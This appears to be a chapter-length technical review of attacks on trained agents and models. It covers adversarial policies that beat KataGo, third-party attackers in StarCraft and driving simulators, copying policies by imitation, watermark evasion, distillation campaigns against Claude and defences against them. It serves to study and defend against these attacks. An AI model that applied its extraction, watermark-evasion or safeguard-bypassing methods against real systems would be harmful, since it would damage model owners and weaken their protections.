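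The simulated wrestlers were clumsy compared with people, but KataGo, the victim in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, was the strongest Go program available to the public. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then tries possible continuations. Each position the search examines counts as a visit. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo played at the level of a weak professional without search, and better than any human with more than about 128 visits per move.

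The attacker had grey-box access. It could submit any board position to KataGo's network and read the output, including a probability for every move, but it did not use the network's weights or gradients. Its own network started from random weights. Like any user of an open program, it also had the rules, the training code, and an archive of KataGo's earlier versions, which the researchers used as increasingly strong practice opponents.

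The attack relied heavily on the victim's move probabilities. When an ordinary Go program looks ahead, it predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense in self-play. The attacker instead queried the victim's network at every position in its search where the victim was to move, and sampled a reply from the returned probabilities. This reproduced the behaviour of a victim without search almost exactly, and roughly predicted one that searched. A server that returned only the chosen move would have made the same attack much harder.

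The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule about passing, a second attacker found a different weakness.

The second attacker makes a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a closed ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside, fills the remaining empty points next to it, and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

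| KataGo's visits per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won most games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

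The ring attack took much more computing than the passing attack. It used about 2,220 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. A version trained with 7.6% was already winning 94% of games at 4,096 visits. The full attack trained on 1.01 million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 56.6 million. Its share of computing was higher than its share of games because the later practice opponents searched deeply, which made each game slow.

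The attacker, which had 14% of the victim's computing power, learned to beat KataGo but very little else about Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about the level of a beginner.

The attackers also partly specialised in the version of KataGo they trained against. Of two attackers, one trained against the latest version and the other against an older, weaker one, each did better against the version it had trained on. While the passing attacker trained against the latest version, its win rate against the older one dropped to about 22%. An owner who replaces a policy can therefore make some of an attacker's training less effective.

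### Using an open program's weakness against other programs

Wang and colleagues then tried the ring attacker, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong. The win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

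Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, transferred the attack far more successfully. He studied the attacker's games and learned to build and trap the ring himself, without computer help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo unconnected with the researchers and the strongest program available on the KGS server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would practically never lose. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero as well, with each searching 100,000 visits per move.

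Pelrine probably did better than the algorithm because he had learned a plan and could adapt it to each reply. The algorithm depended on detailed predictions that were wrong for any program but KataGo.

Other players have since used the ring against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a proprietary program from the Chinese company Tencent. They did not need FineArt's weights. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could learn to beat an open system and then use the same attack on a closed one.

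KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo have a lot in common, which limits how far the result extends. All three learned the same game by self-play, using methods that descend from DeepMind's AlphaZero. Two delivery companies with different simulators and streets may have robots that fail in different ways. Similarly, the patch prepared on OpenVLA had little effect on the unrelated π₀.

KataGo's history also complicates the claim that open models benefit from public scrutiny. Thousands of enthusiasts and professionals had used the program to play and analyse ordinary games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before they did. It took an attacker trained for the purpose to find them, and open weights made that search easier to run.

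Such weaknesses are not limited to open programs. According to Wang and colleagues, another team trained attackers against a private replica of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move. That team's attackers could consult the replica's policy while planning, which people outside the team could not do.

### Attacking as a bystander

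The attackers in Go and sumo were the victim's opponents, but many of the people and machines around a robot on a street have no part in its task. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained such third parties to make a victim fail.

The reduction still works if everyone except the attacker is frozen. With *a*_τ for the actions of all the other third parties, and π_τ for their policy, the dynamics become

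*T*_α(*s′* | *s*, *a*_α) = Σ_{a_ν, a_τ} π_ν(*a*_ν | *s*) π_τ(*a*_τ | *s*) *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*_α, *a*_ν, *a*_τ).

This asks for more than the two-player version did, since pedestrians and cyclists may learn to avoid a vehicle that keeps behaving strangely.

Because a bystander can't see the victim's reward, Peng and colleagues scored the attackers on the victim's visible failures, such as damage to it or delays in its task.

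The attackers also can't see the whole scene at every step. Peng and colleagues assume that they learn only the outcome and the victims' condition when an episode ends. A network with memory then estimates how much each step contributed. It takes the attackers' partial observations, *o*_t, produces an estimated reward *r̂*(*o*_t) for each step, and trains to reduce

(*R* − Σ_t *r̂*(*o*_t))²,

where *R* is the score for the whole episode. If a failed delivery scores 10 and the estimates add up to 7, the loss is 9, and training raises some of the estimates.

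The researchers tested the method in small battles from the video game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator. In StarCraft II, the victim agents fought computer-controlled enemies, and the attackers' units belonged to neither side.

| Victim's task | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large machine against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
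| Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway driving | 100% | 12% |
| Crossing an intersection | 72% | 28% |

These drops are large, but it isn't clear how many of them come from hidden weaknesses in the victims. At the intersection, three attacking cars faced one victim trying to cross, with only two other vehicles present. Any three drivers could delay a car by parking in front of it. A test like the blinded runner would help show whether the victims were confused or just obstructed, but the experiments didn't include one.

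The StarCraft victims had also trained among third-party units that moved at random, so they had not encountered units that acted with a purpose. A delivery robot trained among purposeful pedestrians might cope better. The results still show that an attacker can learn to make a victim fail by using the outcomes of the victim's tasks, without access to its weights, observations or rewards.

### The price in queries

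The number of queries or encounters an attacker needs without the weights depends on what each reply contains. For the linear policy with 100 inputs, the attacker can work out the whole gradient from 101 queries if the replies include the margin. If the robot replies only with "stop" or "forward", the attacker can start with one image that makes it stop and another that makes it go, then repeatedly test the image halfway between the closest "stop" and "forward" images found so far. If the two starting margins are 0.5 and −0.524, five halvings produce an image with a margin of 0.02, at which the robot barely stops.

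From there, the attacker can find how far each input has to move before the reply changes. An input with a weight of −0.1 has to rise by 0.2, and one with a weight of −0.05 has to rise by 0.4. Ten queries per input locate that point quite precisely, so finding the full gradient, apart from its overall scale, takes about 1,000 queries. That is ten times as many as the attacker would need if the margin were visible.

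The fast gradient sign method needs only the signs of the weights, though, and finding those takes fewer queries. If the attacker raises one input by 0.25, the margin moves up or down by 0.025, so the robot goes forward if the weight is negative and keeps stopping if it is positive. One query per input is enough, for a total of about 105, so hiding the score barely protects the policy in this example. The shortcut depends on all the weights having the same size. It would miss a very small negative weight, but inputs with very small weights also matter least to the attack.

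The Atari policies have 28,224 inputs, so the full measurement would take 28,225 queries with scores or about 280,000 without them, and the attacker would have to repeat it for each frame. Practical query attacks only approximate the direction, so they need the hundreds or thousands of queries per observation that Schott and colleagues estimate.

An attacker needs a long period of practice to develop an adversarial policy, but the policy then works in many situations without further measurement. The table compares the published amounts of practice. The last column assumes that the attacker practises in real time against a single copy of the victim, at ten steps a second, ten minutes per Go game and one minute per StarCraft battle.

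| Attack | Practice | What the attacker learned from the victim | Time against one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, motor commands | 5 million steps | Its commands, and sometimes its sensor readings | 6 days |
| Gleave and colleagues, simulated contests | 20 million steps | Its actions in the match | 23 days |
| Peng and colleagues, eight soldiers a side | 2 million battles | Outcomes, and whatever was in view | 4 years |
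| Wang and colleagues, ring attack | 1.01 million games | Its moves, plus its network's output for any position | 19 years |

The StarCraft figure is for two attackers with the learned step-by-step score. With a more traditional reward, they needed 18 million battles.

The attacker queried KataGo far more often than the number of Go games suggests. It searched 600 visits per move, and it had to call the victim's network for every position in that search where it was the victim's turn. If that came to 300 calls per move and 100 moves per game, the million games would have needed about 30 billion calls. Any company would notice that many requests from one customer. Wang and colleagues could make them because they were running KataGo on their own machines.

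They describe a less demanding alternative, in which the attacker first trains its own model to predict the victim's moves. In earlier work on simulated robots, learning to imitate the victim took tens of millions of steps, and they expect Go to need more. So even their attack would still have been possible without access to the victim's network, but they would first have had to copy the policy.

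Even the attacks that need fewer steps look hard to carry out on a street. At ten steps a second, 20 million steps would take about 200,000 ten-second crossings. A robot that makes 40 crossings a day would need nearly 14 years to complete them. A fleet of 200 robots would need only 25 days, but the attacker would have to be at every crossing, in front of the cameras, with something in the road.

The attackers in these experiments avoided such delays by running many games at once, faster than real time. A customer with a copy of a commercial game can do the same, as can someone who downloads a robot's policy and has a suitable simulator. A person who meets the robot only on the pavement can't. Limiting how much an attacker can practise therefore protects a policy more than hiding its weights does, at least against this kind of attack.

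That protection lasts only until someone finds an attack. The ring attack took over a million games to find, but Pelrine could play it after studying the game records. Anyone who learned it from him would not need a graphics processor.

### Hiding which player is the agent

An owner can also make it harder for an attacker to practice against the agent by concealing which matches involve it. DeepMind did this in 2019 with AlphaStar, its agent for StarCraft II. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously on the game's European ranking system. Players could opt in to a chance of facing it, but nobody would tell them which matches were against it.

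The stated purpose of hiding AlphaStar's identity was scientific. Blizzard, the game's publisher, described the games as blind trials and wanted every match played under the same conditions. David Silver, who helped lead the project, told Scientific American that the team wanted it to be "like a blind experiment". Vice's *DeepMind's StarCraft II AI Will Soon Take On Regular Players* gives a reason closer to security: DeepMind didn't want players to tailor their strategies to AlphaStar. But the concern was that tailored strategies would distort the measurement of its strength, so this is not a documented case of hiding an agent's identity to defend it against attackers.

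The precaution would still have hindered an attacker. Suppose one match in 200 is against the agent, and a new trick raises the attacker's chance of winning those matches from 10% to 90%. The attacker's overall win rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. If it wins about half its other matches, it would need roughly 125,000 matches with the trick, and as many without it, to clearly distinguish the difference from chance. An attacker who knew when it was facing the agent could see the improvement within about ten matches against it.

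9to5Google reported that DeepMind would not use the ranked games to train AlphaStar. This made anonymity more useful, because players who recognised the agent could have practised against an opponent that did not adapt to them. However, Blizzard referred to "experimental versions", so a weakness in one might not have been present in another.

An agent's style of play can also identify it. An attacker who noticed unusually regular timing or an odd choice of units could discard the other matches and recover much of the lost efficiency. Anonymity depends on being one of many similar players, which the delivery robot is not. Anyone on the pavement can see that it's a robot, although its owner could hide which version of the policy it is running.

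## Copying a policy from its behaviour

Practising against the delivery robot in the street could take years, and the robot's cameras would record all of it. An attacker might instead record the robot for a few weeks, train a copy that behaves the same way, and practise on the copy at home. A rival company might want a copy to avoid paying for its own training. Researchers call this copying policy extraction or policy stealing, and it doesn't require the weight file.

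### Accuracy and fidelity

Chen and colleagues separate two aims that a copier might have. In accuracy extraction, the copy earns about as much reward as the victim. In fidelity extraction, it acts like the victim, mistakes included. They write the two conditions as

|E[Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ\*)] − E[Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)]| ≤ δ and E[*d*(*a*\*, *a*)] ≤ ξ,

where *a*\* stands for the victim's actions, *a* for the copy's, and *d* for a distance between their action distributions. The tolerances δ and ξ set how close the copy has to be.

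Suppose the delivery robot completes 95 of 100 deliveries and swerves at a certain odd shadow. One copy of its policy completes 96 and ignores the shadow, while another completes 90 and swerves at it. A competitor would want the first copy because it completes more deliveries. An attacker who plans to paint misleading shadows on the pavement would want the second, because tests on the first would never reveal the fault.

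A high-fidelity copy can still earn a much lower reward than the victim. For example, a copy that controls a delivery robot might differ from the victim in only one action out of 1,000, but if that action comes beside a canal, the copy may steer the robot into the water.

Neither copier needs the victim's exact weights, which are much harder to recover because many different weight files produce the same behaviour. In most of the networks that Chen and colleagues studied, reordering the 64 units of a single hidden layer gives about 10⁸⁹ such files. Some units may also never activate, so their weights have no effect on the behaviour. A copy therefore doesn't help an attacker who wants to flip particular bits in the robot's memory, because that requires the real file.

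### Learning from demonstrations

Copiers rely on imitation learning, in which a network learns a task from an expert's demonstrations instead of from a reward. Researchers developed it to teach machines from human demonstrations, but the expert can also be another company's robot. Chen and colleagues prove that extracting a policy amounts to imitation learning, provided the copier searches the same class of policies that the victim's policy came from.

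The simplest method is behavioural cloning. The copier records pairs of observations and actions from the victim, then trains a network to predict the action from the observation. This requires no simulator or reward function, but the recordings contain only situations the victim encountered. If a copied driving policy steers 20 centimetres closer to the kerb than the victim ever did, its camera shows a view that is not in the recordings. The copy is then more likely to make another mistake and end up somewhere even less familiar.

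Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

*J*(copy) ≤ *J*(victim) + *T*²ε,

where *J* is the total cost over *T* steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the copy's error rate in the situations that the victim visits. With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the extra cost can reach 100² × 0.01 = 100. A run of 100 steps can't cost more than 100, so the bound doesn't rule out complete failure.

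For example, a copy might always turn the wrong way out of the depot but agree with the victim at the other 99 steps in the recordings. Its error rate on the recordings is 0.01, yet it spends the whole run in the wrong street. If the copy instead had a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and could never recover from one, 63% of runs would contain a mistake, and the copy would spend an average of 37 steps out of 100 off course. A real robot would spend fewer steps off course because it can recover from many of its mistakes.

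Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger, which corrects the copy as it learns:

1. Record the victim and train a first copy.
2. Run the copy and note the situations it gets into.
3. Find out what the victim would do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the recordings, train again, and repeat.

The bound for a copy that performs well in its own situations is

*J*(copy) ≤ *J*(victim) + *uT*ε,

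where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the copy visits. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the victim takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 1, the extra cost in the same example is at most 1 instead of 100. (DAgger's own guarantee adds a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task.) If the victim might need five steps to recover from a mistake, the limit is 5. For a mistake that nobody can undo, such as driving into the canal early in the run, *u* can be close to 100, and correction then gives no better guarantee than cloning. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) still cites the quadratic growth of errors as a reason to prefer interactive methods.

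The two bounds matter for secrecy because the two methods are available to different attackers. A customer with a query interface can run a copy, save the images from wherever it goes wrong, and submit them to the real policy. A bystander can't query the policy about places the robot never visits, so they are limited to cloning, and have to guess what the robot's cameras saw.

### Copies of small game-playing agents

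Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, tested whether a copy made from a few recordings could help an attacker. They recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 observations of agents playing CartPole. The largest set equals only ten full-length episodes. The attacker did not interfere with the agent during recording, but it could see every reward and had its own copy of the environment. It trained its copy of the agent first on the recordings and then by having it play the game.

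The researchers next generated perturbations on the copies with the fast gradient sign method and counted how many changed the original agent's action. The table gives the average number per 500-step episode.

| Victim's algorithm | Copy from 1,000 observations | From 2,500 | From 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3 | 78 | 175 |
| A2C | 22 | 151 | 156 |
| PPO | 75 | 113 | 174 |

With 5,000 observations, the perturbations changed the victim's action in about a third of all steps. The copies had not trained long enough to play CartPole optimally, so a copy can be useful for attacks before it is useful to a competitor. The experiment has no surrogate trained without recordings for comparison, and perturbations also transfer between separately trained policies, so the table doesn't show how much of the effect comes from imitation.

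Behzadan and Hsu also used the copies' *Q*-values to choose when to attack. They trained an attacker to intervene as rarely as possible, assuming that each intervention would force the victim to take the worst available action. Between six and eleven interventions per episode reduced the victim's score by 478 to 491 points out of about 500. Copies made from 1,000 observations were nearly as useful for this as copies made from 5,000, so a rough copy was apparently enough to identify a bad action.

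#### The imitation stage in Chen and colleagues' attack

In a fuller attack, Chen and colleagues use their classifier to guess which family of algorithms trained the victim policy, then train a network to copy the victim using generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A second network, the discriminator, is trained to tell whether sequences of states and actions came from the victim or the copy, while the copy is trained to make its sequences harder to distinguish from the victim's.

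The copy acts in the environment during training, so the discriminator also scores the copy's behaviour in situations that its own mistakes lead to. The attacker therefore doesn't have to query the victim in those situations, but does need an environment to train the copy in.

If a finished copy scores lower than the victim, the attacker starts again. In one run against a PPO agent on Cart-Pole, the first attempt failed and the second fully matched the victim's reward. The reported 100% accuracy is based on this and describes the best of several attempts, but an attacker who can measure the reward can keep only the best copy.

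In 30 attempts, copies trained with the same family of algorithms as the victim had a good chance of reaching high rewards, while copies trained with a different family rarely did. In another test, a copier who used PPO to copy a victim trained with ACER never matched the victim's reward. Chen and colleagues explain this by the condition in their proof, since a copier who starts from a different algorithm searches a different class of policies.

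To measure fidelity, the researchers gave the victim and the copy the same states, sampled 100 actions from each, and compared the two distributions of actions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when distributions are identical. For PPO on Cart-Pole, the divergence was below 0.05 in 97% of states. Two policies can have a divergence that low and still often choose different actions, so the 97% is not the rate at which the copy chose the same action as the victim. For example, if the victim pushes the cart left 60% of the time in some state and the copy does so 40% of the time, the divergence is only about 0.02 with natural logarithms, or 0.03 with base 2.

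The comparison with other policies is more persuasive. A policy trained from scratch with the victim's algorithm could differ from the victim far more than the copy did, so by this measure, imitation produces a closer match than knowing only the algorithm.

The financial case for copying is weaker. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the imitation stage costs about as much as training a new model. A competitor who already has the environment and a way to score the results could train its own policy. Copying makes more sense if designing the reward function was the expensive part, or if the attacker wants a policy with the victim's particular faults.

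#### Attacks and watermarks

Chen and colleagues used their copies to prepare perturbations for Pong agents and to avoid a watermark, a hidden behaviour that an owner trains into a policy to recognise stolen copies.

The watermark came from other work by Behzadan and Hsu. It uses five artificial states, unlike any in normal play, and prescribes an action for each. During training, the agent earned 1 point for each prescribed action, and any other action ended the episode with a 1-point penalty. The researchers watermarked three Cart-Pole agents for each of A2C, PPO and DQN, and trained them until they scored about 195 in the watermark test.

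For all three algorithms, the copies performed as well as the originals in the ordinary game but behaved quite differently in the watermark test, so an owner who relied on that test would not have recognised them. The copies had learned from ordinary play, which contains none of the five artificial states.

This gap in the copy can also hinder an attacker. The simulated runner that fell over when its opponent lay on the ground was reacting to positions that ordinary opponents don't adopt. A copy trained on recordings of ordinary matches might stay on its feet, so an attacker practising against it would miss the weakness.

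### Copying without the environment

The attacker in *Stealthy Imitation* (2024) can only send lists of numbers to the policy and read the actions it returns. The attacker has no simulator and does not know which inputs are realistic. For example, if one input is a motor temperature that normally lies between 20 and 60 degrees, an attacker who tries values around 0 will collect actions for situations that never arise.

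The method rests on the idea that a policy behaves more simply, and so is easier to imitate, outside the range of inputs it trained on. Inputs on which the policy is harder to imitate are therefore probably closer to those it trained on. To test this, the researchers made 600 guesses about the inputs for each of three simulated robots. The further a guess was from the real inputs, the easier the policy was to imitate, with rank correlations between −0.78 and −0.84.

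The attack starts by assuming that every input follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw inputs from the current guess, send them to the victim and record its actions.
2. Train the copy on these answers.
3. Train another network to distinguish the victim's actions from the copy's.
4. Move the guess towards the inputs on which the copy is easiest to tell from the victim.

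The last step uses a weighted average. If *r̂* measures how badly the copy imitates the victim on input *s*, the new mean is

μ′ = Σ *r̂s* / Σ *r̂*.

For temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 with weights of 1, 1 and 2, the new mean is 90/4 = 22.5, above the unweighted average of 20. The attacker updates the spread of the guess in the same way. When the search budget runs out, the attacker picks the guess on which imitation was hardest and trains a new copy on it, using queries saved for this step.

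On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the copy earned 97% of the victim's return after 5 million queries. The best competing method reached 70% with the same number of queries. Results varied more on other tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the copy earned only 47% of the victim's return after 50 million queries.

The researchers also attacked policies that independent contributors had published for a simulated Panda robot arm. With 10 million queries, the copies achieved about 100% of the victim's performance at reaching for a target, 70% at picking up and placing an object, and 21% at sliding an object to a target. In the sliding task, the arm acts mainly at the start and then waits for the object to arrive, so the copy mostly learned to wait. The standard starting guess for the arm's inputs was already close to the real ones, so the researchers moved it further away to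 make the test harder.

These policies all take fairly short lists of sensor values as input, and the method guesses each value independently. Independent guesses for the pixels of a camera image would produce something like television static, so the results give little evidence about whether the attack would work on a delivery robot that steers by camera. The copies also had almost the same architecture as the victims. Using other architectures hardly affected the search for realistic inputs but made the copy's reward less predictable.

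#### Random answers to unrealistic queries

*Stealthy Imitation* also tests a defence. The owner knows the range of inputs the policy was trained on, so the server can answer any query outside it with a random action. Refusing to answer would reveal where the range ends. The table shows the copy's return after 50 million queries as a share of the victim's.

| Simulated robot | Without the defence | With the defence |
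|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 98% | 0% |
| Walker2D | 101% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 47% | 4% |

The defence works very well against this attacker, and queries within the range still receive the right answers. But it depends on keeping the range secret. Anyone who owns the robot can record its normal sensor readings, and the researchers found that ordinary supervised learning easily copies such policies once the attacker knows the input distribution.

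The defence could also be dangerous on a real robot. On the coldest day of the year, a genuine temperature reading might fall outside the training range, and the robot would then move at random. An owner could use the defence for a public test interface but should be wary of putting it between a robot's sensors and its motors.

### Distillation of language models

Language-model developers usually call this process distillation. They train one model on the outputs of another, which is usually stronger. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The disputes of 2026 concern companies that allegedly distilled a competitor's model without permission.

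In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three were mainly interested in reasoning, coding and the use of software tools.

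Some of the alleged requests would have helped directly with reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against a set of criteria. A laboratory with these grades can train its own policy to get high grades, even if it never copies an answer. Anthropic also reports that distillers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks.

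The evidence for these claims comes largely from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't inspect. The company attributes the campaigns to the three laboratories "with high confidence", based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by industry partners. It reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic also has an interest in the claims, since it sells access to Claude and uses them to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

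OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online journal on national security law.

It is debatable how much of this is wrongdoing. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where industry-standard practice begins. It also said Anthropic had alleged breaches of corporate law, but Anthropic's post alleges violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions, without naming a law.

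In these cases the alleged aim is accuracy, since a competitor wants Claude's programming skill and has no use for its mistakes. The allegations therefore support the commercial reason for secrecy much more than the claim that secrecy makes a model harder to attack. Anthropic's own security argument is about misuse, because it expects illicit copies to lack Claude's safeguards. This is plausible because millions of coding answers would contain few refusals for a copy to learn from, much as the Cart-Pole copies' training data lacked the watermark states. But the company making the copy can train safeguards into it.

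#### Anthropic's October figures

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had sharply reduced distillation. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, puts the reduction in harvested data at about 90% to 99%. That figure rests on a narrower claim that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens", the pieces of text in which Claude works through a problem before it answers. It doesn't show how many final answers they still collected.

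Anthropic measured the effect of its own safeguards. It can count only the extraction it detects, so the remaining 1% to 10% would not include any campaign it missed. The wide range also suggests that the estimate is rough.

Anthropic's safeguards focus on Claude's reasoning because distillers value it more than the final text, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic now controls how reasoning data moves between accounts and uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract that data. It also bans persistent offenders, caps their usage and charges them for blocked queries.

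Anthropic says the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day could block up to 100,000 of them. The company acknowledges that it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and given up significant revenue.

In the same announcement, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) of distilling capabilities from Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. Anthropic cited a US government assessment that GLM-5.3 is the most capable open-weight model so far for cyberattacks. That assessment is evidence of the model's abilities, but it doesn't establish where they came from.

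### Making copying harder

Owners can limit queries, check who is making them, reveal less in each answer, or mark the policy so that they can recognise a copy. Most of these defences were first developed for classifiers, and Chen and colleagues argue that they transfer poorly to agents. Their copier sends no unusual inputs and sees only actions, so hiding the action probabilities doesn't stop it. They still suggest looking for query patterns typical of imitation, which may be difficult if the copier only watches the agent work normally.

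A query limit low enough to stop someone from copying a robot's policy could also stop the robot from working, because ordinary use involves so many queries. If the delivery robot sends ten images a second to the company's server for eight hours a day, it makes 288,000 queries daily. At that rate, a single customer's robot would make the 5 million queries that the copy of Hopper required in about 17 days.

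A person using a language model sends far fewer requests, so limits are more practical there, but they still have to apply to the organisation behind the accounts. The February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer might easily reach. Anthropic says one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The company responded by tightening identity checks for educational, research and start-up accounts and by looking for coordinated activity across accounts. It also shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers.

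Hiding Claude's reasoning removes information that a customer may like to see but can often do without. A robot can't deliver a parcel without showing its actions, but its owner can make them less predictable. Behzadan and Hsu suggest choosing at random among all actions whose expected loss is below a set limit. With a limit of 0.5, the robot on a wide, empty pavement could choose between going forward, worth 6.2, and going left, worth 6.0. Beside the canal, where the values are 5 and −20, it would always take the safe action. They did not test the idea, and the algorithm printed in their paper has the inequality reversed, so it would allow actions whose expected loss is above the limit instead of those below it.

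In *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) train several good policies together so that their combined demonstrations mislead an attacker who tries to copy them. For example, half of a fleet of robots might pass a lamp post on the left and half on the right. A copy that averaged their steering would drive into the post. Zhan and colleagues show that such ensembles exist, but an attacker who could work out which policy each robot was using could imitate just one policy.

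Watermarks may help an owner prove that a policy was copied, but they don't prevent copying. The Cart-Pole experiment suggests that a useful watermark has to affect situations that a copier will record. For instance, the delivery robot might always pause for an unusual length of time at a certain kind of gate. A copy trained on its behaviour would probably pause too, but a careful copier could notice the pause and remove it.

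## What an attacker gains from the training environment

Most of the attackers described so far, including most of those who copied a policy, could run the game or simulator in which the victim had trained. An attacker may know this environment well enough to run or rebuild it. For the delivery robot, this might be a former engineer with a copy of the simulated city. An attacker who lacks the environment may still infer parts of it from the trained policy's behaviour. For example, a customer might work out what kind of paving the robot trained on. An attacker who supplies the simulator or runs the training, such as a dishonest simulator vendor, can alter the environment and so influence what the policy learns.

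### What a simulator reveals

A well-trained policy's behaviour depends largely on its task. The best action in each state follows from the dynamics, the rewards and the discount factor through the Bellman equation,

*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) = Σ_{s′} *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) [*r* + γ max_{a′} *Q*\*(*s′*, *a′*)],

where *Q*\* is the expected return from taking action *a* and then acting as well as possible. The victim's weights don't appear in the equation. Someone with the simulator and the reward function can estimate *Q*\* by training an agent of their own.

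Any competent policy turns left beside the canal, whatever its weights are, because turning left has a value of 5 and going forward has a value of −20. Two good policies could easily choose differently on the wide pavement, where the values are 6.2 and 6.0. An attacker with the simulator can therefore predict the victim's behaviour best where a wrong action does the most harm.

A simulator can be as useful to an attacker as the policy's design. A former engineer who remembers the architecture and hyperparameters but doesn't have the simulated city has nothing to train on. An attacker who has the city can train a surrogate with a standard algorithm, which can work even if the victim used a different one, as it did on Atari games.

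The simulator also reveals which situations the engineers anticipated. If none of its pedestrians ever lies down, an attacker has good reason to try lying down in front of the robot.

When the task is public, as with a commercial game, hiding the weights protects only what is specific to one network. That protection can still matter because an attack on one network may not work on another. For example, the attacking policy trained against KataGo rarely beat other Go programs.

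### Eavesdropping instead of practising

A company that keeps its simulator private prevents outsiders from training a surrogate in it. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests how much protection this gives if the attacker can eavesdrop on the agent as it runs. Its example is a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, which sends actions back on a separate channel. The attacker can read and alter the images, but encryption may hide the actions, the rewards or both.

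The attacker trains a proxy, which is a surrogate that learns a related task instead of the victim's own. If the attacker has only images, the proxy learns to predict the next frame. The victim causes some of the movement between frames, so the proxy has to learn something about how the victim acts. The attacker then uses the proxy's gradient to perturb images, as with any surrogate.

The researchers attacked DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Random noise alone hurt these agents badly, so the researchers first trained the agents to tolerate it. Otherwise an attack might have succeeded only because the agents couldn't cope with noise. They plotted the score against the size of the perturbation, and compared each proxy with a surrogate that had trained in the game.

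| Overheard besides the images | What the proxy predicts | Effect on the victim's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The next frame | Generally a smaller loss than with the surrogate; about the same in Breakout |
| Rewards | The discounted rewards still to come | Usually takes a larger perturbation to match the surrogate |
| Actions | The victim's next action | About the same loss as with the surrogate in all four games |
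| Rewards and actions | Any of these | As above, and the attacker can also choose when to strike |

Hiding the environment therefore gave little protection when the attacker could see the victim's actions. This was true even though the imitating proxy had a different architecture from the victims. Breakout may be the exception for the frame-predicting proxy because nothing in the game moves unpredictably, whereas Pong has an opponent whose paddle the victim doesn't control.

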